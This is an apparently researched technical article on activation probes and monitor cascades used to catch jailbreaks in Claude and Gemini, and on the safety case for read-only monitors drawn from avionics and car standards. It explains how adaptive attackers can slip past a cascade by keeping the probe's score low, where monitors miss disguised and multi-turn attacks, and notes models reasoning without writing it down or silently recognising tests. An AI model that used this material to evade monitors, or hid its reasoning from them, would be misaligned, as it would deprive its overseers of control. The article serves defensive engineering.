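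Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic originally published for its earlier system, but the version of that system in their own comparison had a rate of only 0.073%. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which here means a single method that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

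The production system's one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but a single case is weak evidence of an improvement. If the system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two text monitors, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The results support the conclusion that the probe let the system use much less compute without obviously weakening it, but they do not establish that the probe made the system stronger.

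Two abstracts by Cunningham and colleagues give different figures for this work. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, gives a 5.4-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 red-teaming queries for the cascade of two text monitors, which has no probe. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the 40-fold saving, the 0.05% refusal rate and the 1,700 hours of the production system.

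### Long prompts and the Gemini cascade

A cascade also needs a first stage that works on the inputs it will receive in use. The Gemini mean probe described earlier would have sent almost none of the attacks in very long prompts to the larger monitor.

For their cascade, Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with rolling attention windows, which worked on long prompts despite being trained on short ones. Some text monitors did much worse. The table compares this probe with three versions of Gemini 2.5 that received the prompt and instructions to judge it. Flash-Lite is the smallest version and Pro is the largest.

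| Test | Selected probe | Flash-Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 55.4% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 27.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 10.6% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Newly disguised attacks missed | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 25.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
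| Weighted error over all tests | 2.64% | 3.71% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The probe did better than Flash on long prompts and known jailbreaks but worse on multi-turn conversations, likely in part because its training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones. Engineers therefore have to test other changes in input besides longer prompts, since success on one kind of input does not carry over to the others.

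A cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts were equally long, this would mean sending about 2% of them to Flash. Sending about 8% gave the lowest error, and sending more increased it.

Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's additional reasoning. But the error bars are wide and most overlap, so the large difference in cost is much more certain than the small differences in error.

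### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack until it works. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of such attacks. They cite other researchers who argue that preventing these attacks is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

In the team's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once to disguise it, without any feedback from the monitors, and the selected probe still missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. The team had first built a more complicated version that used feedback over repeated attempts, but it was not significantly more successful. A persistent human attacker might still do better.

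Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that cascades may make an attacker's task easier. An attacker who can reliably get a low score from the probe doesn't have to evade the larger monitor. The production system for Claude has the same weakness, because the probe's score alone determines which exchanges go to the text monitor. The combined score helps only with exchanges that have scored above the first threshold.

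Tests against the complete system are therefore more informative than tests on a fixed collection of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a fixed collection, a probe followed by a text monitor could be more robust than the text monitor alone while using a hundredth of the compute. Their live red-teaming is better evidence about the production system because participants could respond to its refusals.

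Even the results of live tests depend on who takes part. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak against the cascade of two text monitors either, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced in October 2026 that the company had met its goal of building an automated internal system for finding jailbreaks that matches or exceeds the combined abilities of its bounty participants. Anthropic had compared the system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Automated testing lets a developer find weaknesses sooner, but an attacker with comparable tools could make far more attempts than the human red-teamers did in their 1,736 hours.

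### Production use in late 2026

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use probes, but some cascades begin with text rather than activations. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a fast text classifier to identify requests about biology, followed by a monitor that uses more compute if necessary.

Anthropic has also begun to use larger tools that read activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that translates activations into text. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the base model. One writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations. Before the release of Claude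 Opus 4.6, this method helped Anthropic find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not write this down.

Producing each description requires running a copy of the base model, which takes far more computation than running a probe. Such a tool would therefore fit better in a later stage of a cascade than in the first.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The company's interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

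Lindsey nevertheless considers monitors that read activations increasingly urgent, because models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a cascade meant to catch a model's own misbehaviour, a second stage that reads only the text may therefore wrongly cancel a probe's warning about a problem that does not appear in the text.

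## The safety argument for leaving the base network undisturbed

All the monitors described so far leave the base network's weights unchanged. This is one of their main attractions for engineers of aircraft and cars, because evidence that a safety-critical system works takes a long time to collect and applies only to the version tested.

Civil aviation is an extreme case. *Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2012) puts the acceptable risk of a catastrophic fault in an airliner's electronics at one in a billion. Engineers would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone. No team can run that many trials even once, so approval also depends heavily on how developers produced the software. All of this evidence applies only to that particular program.

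### The argument in steps

In the notation introduced earlier, the base network computes f(x) = Ψ(Φ(x)), and the monitor m reads a copy of the activations z = Φ(x). The argument then goes as follows:

1. Developers tested, and perhaps certified, one particular function f.
2. The monitor only reads, so f(x) stays the same for every input x.
3. Everything the developers found out about f therefore remains true.
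4. Only the monitor and the response to its warnings need new evidence.

The claim that f(x) stays the same for every input is much stronger than the claim that the network performs about as well as before. Suppose a network classifies 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, and scores 95% again after retraining. Both versions make 500 mistakes, but the new version could fail on up to 500 images that the old one got right. Adding a read-only monitor leaves the network's answers unchanged on all 10,000 images, and on images that nobody has tested.

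Once somebody acts on the warnings, the complete system no longer computes f. It computes

F(x) = f(x) if m(z) ≤ τ, and F(x) = r(x) if m(z) > τ,

where r is the response, such as refusing a request or handing control back to a driver. The old results are still useful, because engineers can combine the recorded answers with the monitor's verdicts on the same images. At the rates that Xiao and colleagues reported for their self-checking monitor, the network with 500 mistakes would leave 184 mistakes among 9,136 accepted answers, an error rate of 2% instead of 5%. But the old tests cannot show whether the response to the other 864 images is safe.

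The table shows how well the argument fits different systems.

| System | Is there tested behaviour to preserve? | Does every output stay the same until somebody acts on a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Certified flight software with a separate monitor | Yes, with formal approval | Yes |
| Vision network with a box monitor | Yes, for conditions like those in the tests | Yes |
| Language model with a probe | Only what the developer evaluated | Yes |
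| Language model with altered activations | Only what the developer evaluated | No |
| Language model after further training | Only what the developer evaluated | No |

Each "yes" in the last column assumes that the monitor doesn't delay the base network or cause small rounding differences. Engineers have to check both assumptions on the real hardware.

### Four constraints from avionics

The argument is older than activation probes and comes from runtime verification, a branch of software engineering in which monitors check a running program against written rules. *Copilot* (Pike, Goodloe and colleagues, 2010) presented a language for writing monitors for systems in which a late answer counts as a failure. The team later summed up its requirements as "FaCTS", short for functionality, certifiability, timing, and size, weight and power.

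Functionality means that the monitor must not change what the program does unless the program has broken a rule. In one of the 2010 examples, a controller must shut off an engine if its temperature rises by more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds. The monitor reads the temperature every 0.1 seconds and compares each reading with the one from 0.2 seconds earlier. If the readings are 90.0, 91.0 and 92.5 degrees, the rise is 2.5 degrees, so the monitor checks whether the controller has shut off the engine and reports a failure only if the engine is still running.

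Under the certifiability constraint, adding a monitor should not force developers to recertify the program, or should at least keep recertification easy. Most popular monitoring tools inserted their checks into the program itself. In avionics, that program may already be certified under a standard such as DO-178B, and changing it could force developers to certify it again. Copilot instead generates a separate program that reads the original program's variables.

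The monitor must not make the program miss a deadline. If a controller runs every 10 milliseconds and takes up to 7, the monitor must always finish within the remaining 3. A monitor that usually takes 1 millisecond but occasionally takes 5 could therefore cause a missed deadline. To avoid this, Copilot's monitors take a constant amount of time, and they can also run on a separate processor.

A monitor that reads a program from outside may read at the wrong moment. Suppose a variable should repeat the values 0, 1, 1. If the monitor misses the second 0, it records 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and reports a fault that never happened. Pike and colleagues deal with this by giving the monitor and the program a shared clock and a fixed schedule.

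Size, weight and power limit the monitor because an embedded processor may have only a few kilobytes of memory. *Monitor Synthesis for Software Health Management* (Pike, Goodloe and colleagues, 2011) reports that in flight tests on a small unmanned aircraft, each monitor needed fewer than about 100 C expressions, and the compiled programs took up about 10 kilobytes. The paper also reports that the monitors did not disturb any of the four FaCTS properties. The weights of a linear probe on 4,096 activations take up about as much memory as one of these programs.

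### From flight software to neural networks

*R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) calls a similar set of requirements "unobtrusiveness." R2U2 is a monitoring system for unmanned aircraft and other machines, and what counts as unobtrusive depends on the machine. The Swift, an unmanned aircraft, already had flight certification, so R2U2 could only read from its system bus, the shared channel through which components exchange data. On NASA's Autonomy Operating System, R2U2 could also publish messages to the bus.

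R2U2 can monitor software that nobody may modify, provided that the software publishes the values R2U2 needs. This condition is a problem for monitors of hidden layers, because a neural network's program normally returns only the final answer and discards the intermediate activations. To read them, engineers may have to add a second output, which changes the program even though the weights stay the same. A team that expects to monitor a network should therefore add this output before testing and certification, even if the monitor itself comes later.

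In their 2025 survey, Schotschneider and colleagues apply the argument directly to neural networks. They state that non-intrusive monitors preserve a network's certification and compliance, but give no argument or source for this. Pike and colleagues were more cautious in their 2010 paper, claiming only that reading a program from outside may make recertifying it less onerous, not that it removes the need to do so.

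The cautious version of the argument is easier to defend because the monitor adds a component to the approved system. Somebody has to assess that component, which may be able to stop a vehicle or block an answer. Pike and colleagues also noted in 2012 that certification did not yet take runtime monitors into account, although there were good reasons to do so.

### Freedom from interference in cars

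Car makers have a formal version of the same requirement. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines four levels of strictness, from ASIL A to ASIL D. According to AUTOSAR (2024), an industry body that standardises car software, developers who combine software of different levels must either develop all of it to the highest level present or ensure "freedom from interference", so that lower-rated components cannot disturb higher-rated ones.

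The 2011 edition defines the term as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. A cascading failure occurs when one component's failure causes another to fail. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes this definition and points out that it omits cases where a component makes another fail while working perfectly itself. For example, a monitor could issue correct warnings but keep the memory so busy that the network's answers arrive too late. Read literally, the definition would not count this as a cascading failure, because the monitor has not failed.

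AUTOSAR lists four groups of faults that can cause interference: memory, timing, execution, and the exchange of information. Two memory faults are especially relevant to a probe. The monitor might overwrite activations that the network still needs, or it might read a layer while the network is updating it and get a mixture of values from two images. Memory partitioning prevents the overwriting because the operating system puts the monitor and the network in separate areas of memory, and neither can modify the other's area. The two programs still have to coordinate to prevent mixed readings.

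Engineers may also have to protect the monitor from the network, because a monitor that a car relies on to catch dangerous errors may need a higher safety level than the network. A cheap probe can then become expensive to develop, since the probe and the software around it both need all the work that the higher level requires.

Freedom from interference is weaker than independence. According to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, independence also requires that two components not fail from a common cause. A probe can leave the network undisturbed and still fail on the same foggy image as the network, because it reads the network's activations.

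ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), adapts the required work to the alteration for systems that were already in production when it was published, so developers do not have to start over after every change. This is practical for ordinary software, where engineers can often trace which functions use a changed line of code. Retraining a neural network can change millions of weights, each of which may affect many different answers, so it is hard to identify any old safety evidence that still holds.

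### Aviation guidance on machine learning

Aviation rules for machine learning are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, names the agency's existing *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* as its basis.

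*EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) describes Level 1 as AI that assists people and Level 2 as AI that works with them. The proposal is a general framework for systems that learn from data, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply it to individual areas of aviation. While these rules are developing, it seems safest to treat the non-interference argument as sound engineering reasoning that a developer must still justify to the regulator, not as an established certification rule.

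### Side effects of changing the network

Developers have several ways to build safety into the base network itself. They can train it to classify inputs alongside its main task, which usually means minimising a combined loss,

L = L_main + λ · L_monitor.

Both parts of the loss depend on the shared weights in Φ, so training that improves the classification can also change the network's answers. The number λ controls how much the classification counts toward the loss.

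Guan and colleagues measured the side effects of two other approaches, further training and steering, in three open language models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For further training, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make the better of two example answers more likely than the worse one.

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, but not its weights. In its simplest form, it replaces z with z + αv, where the vector v points from unsafe towards safe answers and α sets the strength. The later layers then compute Ψ(z + αv) instead of Ψ(z). This changes the model's outputs even though its weights stay frozen, so the non-interference argument does not apply to steering. Guan and colleagues tested three versions. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes v from the difference between paired examples, probe-based steering takes it from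 a trained probe, and flow-based steering learns a more flexible transformation.

They also gave the original models ordinary further training on Alpaca-Cleaned, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. The table shows averages over the three models. The AIM jailbreak has the model play an amoral character, and the refusal suppression jailbreak forbids it to use the usual phrases of refusal. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

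| Version | AIM attacks that succeed | Refusal-suppression attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 41.1% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 65.9% | 78.8% | 74.7% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 65.3% | 79.0% | 71.3% |
| CAA | 40.7% | 29.1% | 21.7% | 66.3% | 79.0% | 75.3% |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9% | 28.9% | 20.3% | 65.7% | 78.8% | 76.0% |
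| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 19.8% | 28.1% | 61.6% | 78.2% | 79.3% |
| Ordinary further training | 73.5% | 39.4% | 16.9% | 66.1% | 70.3% | 80.0% |

Flow-based steering lowered the average MMLU score of three models from 65.9% to 61.6%. The whole loss came from the smallest model, which fell from 57.6% to 43.2%, while the other two improved slightly. A side effect measured on one model may differ on another, so developers have to test the altered version of their own model.

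Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The HumanEval scores of individual models are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each model was tested on only 50 problems. If so, DPO's apparent loss of 3.4 points amounts to five answers out of 150. DPO had a larger but uneven effect on refusals. The smallest model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 47.6% to 69.2%, while the 8-billion-parameter model's fell slightly.

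Steering can have the opposite of the intended effect. In a separate test on the 8-billion-parameter model, Guan and colleagues increased the strength of CAA at one layer to 4, which raised the share of successful attacks from 38.8% to 61.8%. The same setting reduced refusals of harmless requests from 11.5% to 2.0%, so it apparently made the model more compliant in general.

The strongest evidence for leaving a tested model alone comes from the ordinary further training, which had nothing to do with safety. On the largest model, it raised the success rate of AIM attacks from 23.3% to 96.2%. The model's MMLU score also rose from 75.0% to 76.8%, and its HumanEval score from 76% to 92%. A team that repeated only these two ability tests would have concluded the model had improved. A read-only probe could not have caused any of these changes.

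### A separate branch that shares the early layers

A monitor can have trained layers of its own and still leave the base network undisturbed, as the single retrained layer in the 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues does. If Ψ is the model's final layer and Ψ′ is the retrained copy, the system computes

z = Φ(x), y = Ψ(z) and m = Ψ′(z).

The monitor's training changes only Ψ′, so the answer y stays the same.

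Cunningham and colleagues considered training the main model to recognise or resist harmful requests, but preferred a separate branch for three reasons. Training the main model could have side effects on its performance, would make it harder to patch, and would complicate an already complex training process. With a separate branch, the developer can respond to a new jailbreak by retraining Ψ′ on examples of it and installing the new branch, which leaves every answer to an ordinary question unchanged.

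The base network must also stay isolated while the system runs. In a typical language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the branch's question, placed after the prompt, cannot change the prompt's activations. But the question could influence the reply if it were still in the conversation when the model began replying, so the system has to process it separately or remove it first. Cunningham and colleagues also note that this extra work may delay the start of the reply.

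Although the branch is isolated from the base model's answers, attacks on the base model can still affect it because the branch and the base model both depend on Φ. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor integrated into the model under attack could be less robust than a standalone classifier when attackers target the monitor directly.

### An unchanged network keeps its faults

Leaving a system unchanged preserves the evidence for its safety, but it also preserves any fault that the evidence missed. In August 2005, the autopilot on Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, sharply changed the aircraft's pitch and airspeed shortly after take-off. Pike and colleagues (2012) explain that one accelerometer had failed earlier, so the computer was using a backup. When the backup also failed, the software went back to the first accelerometer, because its designers had assumed that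 the two would never be out of order at the same time. The software also had not reported the first failure, so nobody had repaired the accelerometer. The software was certified and had been extensively tested, and leaving it unchanged would have preserved the error along with the certification.

A monitor might catch such an error, but non-interference does not guarantee that it will. In the flight tests, five tubes measured air pressure to determine the aircraft's speed, and monitors on four processors compared the readings. When the team blocked one or two tubes, the monitors still arrived at a good value. When the team blocked three, the processors agreed on a wrong value. In their 2011 presentation, Pike and colleagues remark that they had not thought to monitor for a tube covered with tape.

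Gathering evidence that the monitor itself is correct can also take a lot of work. Pike and colleagues assume that nothing else will catch a monitor's mistakes. They generated millions of random monitors and checked that each compiled version gave the same results as a reference version. They also used a tool that can prove, for a limited number of steps, that two independently generated versions behave identically. These methods show that a monitor correctly implements its rule. A trained probe has no written rule, so similar checks could confirm that its arithmetic is correct but not whether its classifications are right. To test its classifications, engineers need labelled examples from the conditions in which the probe will operate.

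The argument is weakest where developers never adequately validated the base network. AIM attacks succeed 41% of the time against Guan and colleagues' original models, so leaving those networks unchanged would preserve a poor safety result. Language models are generally more likely than flight software to have this problem. Their developers run many evaluations, but people can ask about almost anything, and further attacks keep succeeding after release. A probe may still be the right choice for such a model because it requires few resources and is easy to replace, and these practical advantages do not depend on any earlier certification.

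### When to change the network instead

The results for DPO are the strongest argument for changing the base network. DPO cut the success rate of both kinds of attack by more than 90%, with almost no effect on general knowledge or mathematics. If a developer has not yet released the model, or plans to evaluate a new version anyway, testing this change adds little work.

Changing the network is also better when there is no safe response to a warning. If a vision network often misses pedestrians in the rain, a monitor that detects every miss would help a slow delivery robot, which can stop. It would help a car on a motorway much less, because stopping there is dangerous, so the car needs a network that makes fewer mistakes.

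Schotschneider and colleagues consider it impractical to retrain deployed networks whenever a new kind of failure appears. A monitor can watch for such failures until the next version is ready. This suggests that developers should first improve the network as far as they can, then test it, freeze it and add the monitor. Freezing can also help preserve safety training. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the success rate of AIM attacks on the DPO models rose from 2.7% to 43.6%.

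Guan and colleagues also tested whether a probe could make up for this loss. On the 14-billion-parameter DPO model, the two kinds of attack together succeeded 5.8% of the time before the ordinary further training and 50.0% afterwards. Blocking the answers that the probe flagged cut the latter figure to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Before the further training, the probe reduced successful attacks from 5.8% to 2.1%. The experiment used the replay arrangement described earlier, in which the probe reads the activations of a separate, larger model. It therefore shows that safety training and monitoring can work well together, but not that a probe on the altered model itself would have done as well.

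## Remaining sources of disturbance, and what happens after a warning

A monitor that writes nothing back to the base network can still change the timing of the network's output, and occasionally the output itself. Copying activations takes time and memory, the monitor may use the same processor as the network, and adding a tap can change how the network's software carries out its calculations. Engineers can measure these effects and reduce most of them. Once somebody acts on a warning, however, the whole system behaves differently by design, and false alarms start to cause harm.

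### A missed deadline

Suppose a car's vision network has 50 ms to process each camera image. The network takes 42 ms, copying the activations takes 3 ms, and the monitor takes 6 ms. If these steps run one after another, they take 51 ms. Monitoring doesn't change the network's answer, but the car gets it 1 ms too late.

Running the monitor in parallel can solve this if the tap is early enough. If the network reaches the tapped layer after 30 ms, the copy is ready at 33 ms and the monitor finishes at 39 ms, before the network does. If the tap is at the last layer, copying can start only at 42 ms, so the monitor still finishes at 51 ms. The car must then either act on an unchecked answer or miss the deadline.

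This calculation assumes that the monitor does not slow the network. NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*, a guide to the chip maker's software for running trained networks, explains that tasks running at the same time on a GPU share its computing units, caches and memory bandwidth. If this sharing slowed the network by 20%, the network would take 50.4 ms, not counting the monitor's own running time.

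### Measured delays in language models

The copied activations can be large. In an example from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models on servers, the activations of four layers for an 8,000-token text take up 268 MB. The server has to reserve memory in advance for the copies from all the requests it is processing, or it may run out.

The delay depends heavily on how the software makes the copies. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) compares tools that copy the activations of every layer out of the GPU. One tool made the model wait for each copy, and even at one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 ms for the first token instead of 12 to 34 ms. The paper's own tool, which copies in the background, added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second.

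Waiting for copies also prevents servers from recording the model's sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it for each new input. Servers often use this important shortcut so that the main processor doesn't have to start every operation separately. The recording fixes the data's size and memory addresses, as *OrigaMI* (2026) explains, so engineers cannot simply attach a monitor afterwards.

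*Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) tests probes that run inside such a recording. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the first design cut throughput, the work the server completes per second, by 52.8%. Reading only one of the 28 layers and merging the probe's operations reduced the loss to 0.94%, which is within the normal variation between runs. In another test, the probe did not seem to reduce throughput, but it was outside the recording and had collected no data.

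### How a tap can change the answer

Before a network goes into use, a compiler usually converts it into a faster program for a particular chip. One of its main techniques is fusion, which merges several operations into one, such as a layer's weighted sums and the ReLU step that follows. The GPU then never writes the sums to its main memory, which saves time. If a monitor needs these sums, the compiler has to keep the two operations separate.

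NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* warns that marking intermediate values as outputs can prevent optimisations and so change the network's results. NVIDIA's *Engine Tools and Debugging* reports that marking a value for inspection can also slow the network. It describes a setting that exposes only values that still exist after fusion. This setting keeps the network fast, but the monitor may have to read a different point from the one its designers wanted.

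The results can change because computers round numbers, and the order of operations affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

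NVIDIA does not expect such small differences to affect a network's overall accuracy much. But they can change which of two nearly tied categories the network picks, and in a language model one different token can change all the text after it. Either change would invalidate the safety argument, which depends on identical answers.

Rebuilding the program can slightly change the network's outputs, even without a tap. NVIDIA's compiler times several ways of doing each calculation and picks the fastest, so two builds of the same network may use different methods. A finished build should give identical outputs every time it runs on the GPU it was made for. Engineers should therefore include the tap in the build they test and certify, and keep using that build whether the monitor is on or off.

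### Keeping the monitor and the network apart

Running the monitor in parallel usually shortens the delay but does not guarantee a maximum, because both programs still share hardware. Stronger guarantees require reserved resources. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* describes how NASA researchers run monitors under ARINC 653, an aviation standard that combines memory partitioning with fixed time slots for each program. A monitor that crashes or misses its deadline then cannot delay the program it watches. Goodloe would ideally like a mathematical proof for each complete system that the monitor does not interfere with the program, but the group had not yet developed a general theory for this. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU provides some separation in hardware by giving each partition its own share of a GPU's computing units and memory.

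A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, can divide one computer in a similar way. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) used one to run a neural network under Linux in one domain and a safety monitor with a simple backup controller in another. Each domain has its own processor cores and memory, and the hypervisor can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth. This separation is mainly meant to protect the safety functions from the network, but it also limits how much the monitor can disturb the network.

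In their tests, more than 99% of 64-byte messages travelled between the domains and back in 10 microseconds or less. Activations are much larger. The later layer in the earlier size comparison has 100,352 values, or about 200,000 bytes, so engineers would have to measure its copying time separately. In one of the test systems, a motor-driven pendulum, the slowest of 10,000 cycles took 3.976 ms of the 4 ms available.

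A monitor that runs on a dedicated circuit can avoid competing for the processor. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) presents a monitor on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure as a custom circuit. The monitor uses eight summary values from the input, two hidden layers and the output, such as the share of activations that are zero and the largest activation in a layer. A circuit can update these values as the activations pass, without storing the whole layer. The monitor then checks whether each value is within the range normally seen for the predicted category, much like the box monitors described earlier.

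TERMon makes this decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 billionths of a second at its highest speed. This time does not depend on how busy the software is. But in the prototype, an ordinary processor ran the network and calculated the eight values, and the two cycles do not include that work. The experiment therefore does not show that a complete hardware monitor would leave the network undisturbed.

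Sateesan and Dushku's monitor detects some problems much better than others. It flagged between 66.5% and 100% of images after random memory errors had seriously damaged the network's weights, but only 13.6% of images from an unfamiliar dataset. For comparison, it flagged 1.03% of normal images.

### Tests with the monitor on and off

Engineers can test for non-interference by running the same inputs with the monitor on and off.

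| What to compare | How to compare it | What could hide a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Check every output bit for bit | Looking only at overall accuracy |
| Timing | Compare the slowest runs under the heaviest expected load | Looking only at average times |
| Memory | Compare peak use with the largest inputs and the most simultaneous requests | Testing one small input at a time |

Starting with two runs with the monitor off helps engineers see how much the results vary on their own. For a language model, they also have to keep the random choice of tokens and the way the server groups requests the same across runs, since both can change the output. A separate comparison with the original build, which has no tap, shows whether the tap changed anything. Engineers also need to confirm that the monitor was collecting data when it was on.

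The slowdown from reading hidden states can depend heavily on the load. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares the project's own tool with the one built into vLLM. The built-in tool slowed prompt processing by 20% with one request at a time and by 42% with 32. The project's tool slowed it less as the load rose, from 14% with one request to 2.7% with 32.

Timing tests cannot rule out rare delays. If 10,000 independent runs all meet the deadline, engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.03%. At 20 images per second, that rate would allow about 22 missed deadlines an hour. A system with strict deadlines therefore also needs reserved resources and an analysis of the longest possible running time.

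### Switching to a simpler controller

Passing these tests shows that the monitor is harmless as long as nobody acts on its warnings. In machines, a common way to act on them is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable controller that engineers cannot fully trust, a simpler one that they can, and a monitor that switches control between the two.

In the pendulum experiment, a small neural network keeps the pendulum upright, and a conventional controller takes over if necessary. Nesti and colleagues first estimated the states from which the conventional controller could still recover. They describe this region with the formula

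xᵀPx < 1,

where x contains the two angles of the device and their rates of change, and P is a matrix calculated in advance. If the value reaches 1, the conventional controller takes over, and the network gets control back only when the value falls below 0.1. At a value of 0.5, either controller may therefore be in charge, depending on what happened before. This gap prevents rapid switching back and forth.

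Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the safe controller limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it until a person allows it to continue. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within its 100 ms cycle.

Both monitors use physical measurements such as angles and distances. The team mentions a network's activations as another possible trigger but did not test them. The pendulum's formula shows whether the backup controller can still take over safely, whereas a probe's warning shows only that the network's answer may be wrong. By then, a car may be too close to an obstacle to stop, so a system that uses a probe still needs a separate check that its backup will work.

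In aircraft, as in cars, the monitor may need a higher safety level than the network. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues explain in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that runtime assurance can lower the requirements for the complex function but shifts most of the certification work to the monitor and the switching logic. Goodloe points out that if there are several monitors, engineers also have to check that their responses are safe in combination.

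### Blocking requests and counting false alarms

A language service can respond to a warning by refusing the request or stopping the answer. This is simpler than taking control of a moving machine, but the warning may come after the user has read part of a harmful answer. If the model generates 50 tokens per second, holding back the latest 16 gives the monitor about a third of a second to react, but delays the answer by the same amount for every user.

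Blocking also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the harmful requests. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 8.3% of its warnings are correct. The table shows how this share changes when one of the numbers changes.

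| Case | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| True positive rate of 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 harmful requests | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

Catching every harmful request hardly changes the share. A lower false positive rate helps far more, which is one reason to use a cascade.

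In a machine that processes a continuous stream of images, the monitor can instead wait for repeated warnings. TERMon raises an alarm only if it flags at least two of the last three images. If it flags each normal image with probability p, the chance of a false alarm in any group of three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p = 1.03%, this is about 0.03%. At 20 images per second, about 23 groups an hour would still produce a false alarm. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags out of six would give one false alarm per 9.2 million images, or about one every five days at this speed. Both calculations assume the flags are independent, but successive camera images look alike, so an odd reflection could set off several flags in a row. Waiting also delays the response to a real fault, and a problem that affects only one image never raises an alarm.

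### Safety gain and availability cost

True and false positive rates treat all errors alike and ignore what the system does after a warning. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measures that can take both into account. They give every outcome one score for safety and another for progress with the system's task, and then average over the test cases:

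- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the safety score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score of a perfect network minus the safety score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the task score without the monitor minus the task score with it.

In the simplest version, a wrong answer without a warning gets a safety score of 0, a correct answer with a warning gets a task score of 0, and both scores are otherwise 1. The safety gain is then the share of all cases that are errors the monitor catches, and the availability cost is the share that are correct answers it flags. If harmful requests count as the errors, the safety gain for the million requests is 0.00009 and the availability cost is 0.001.

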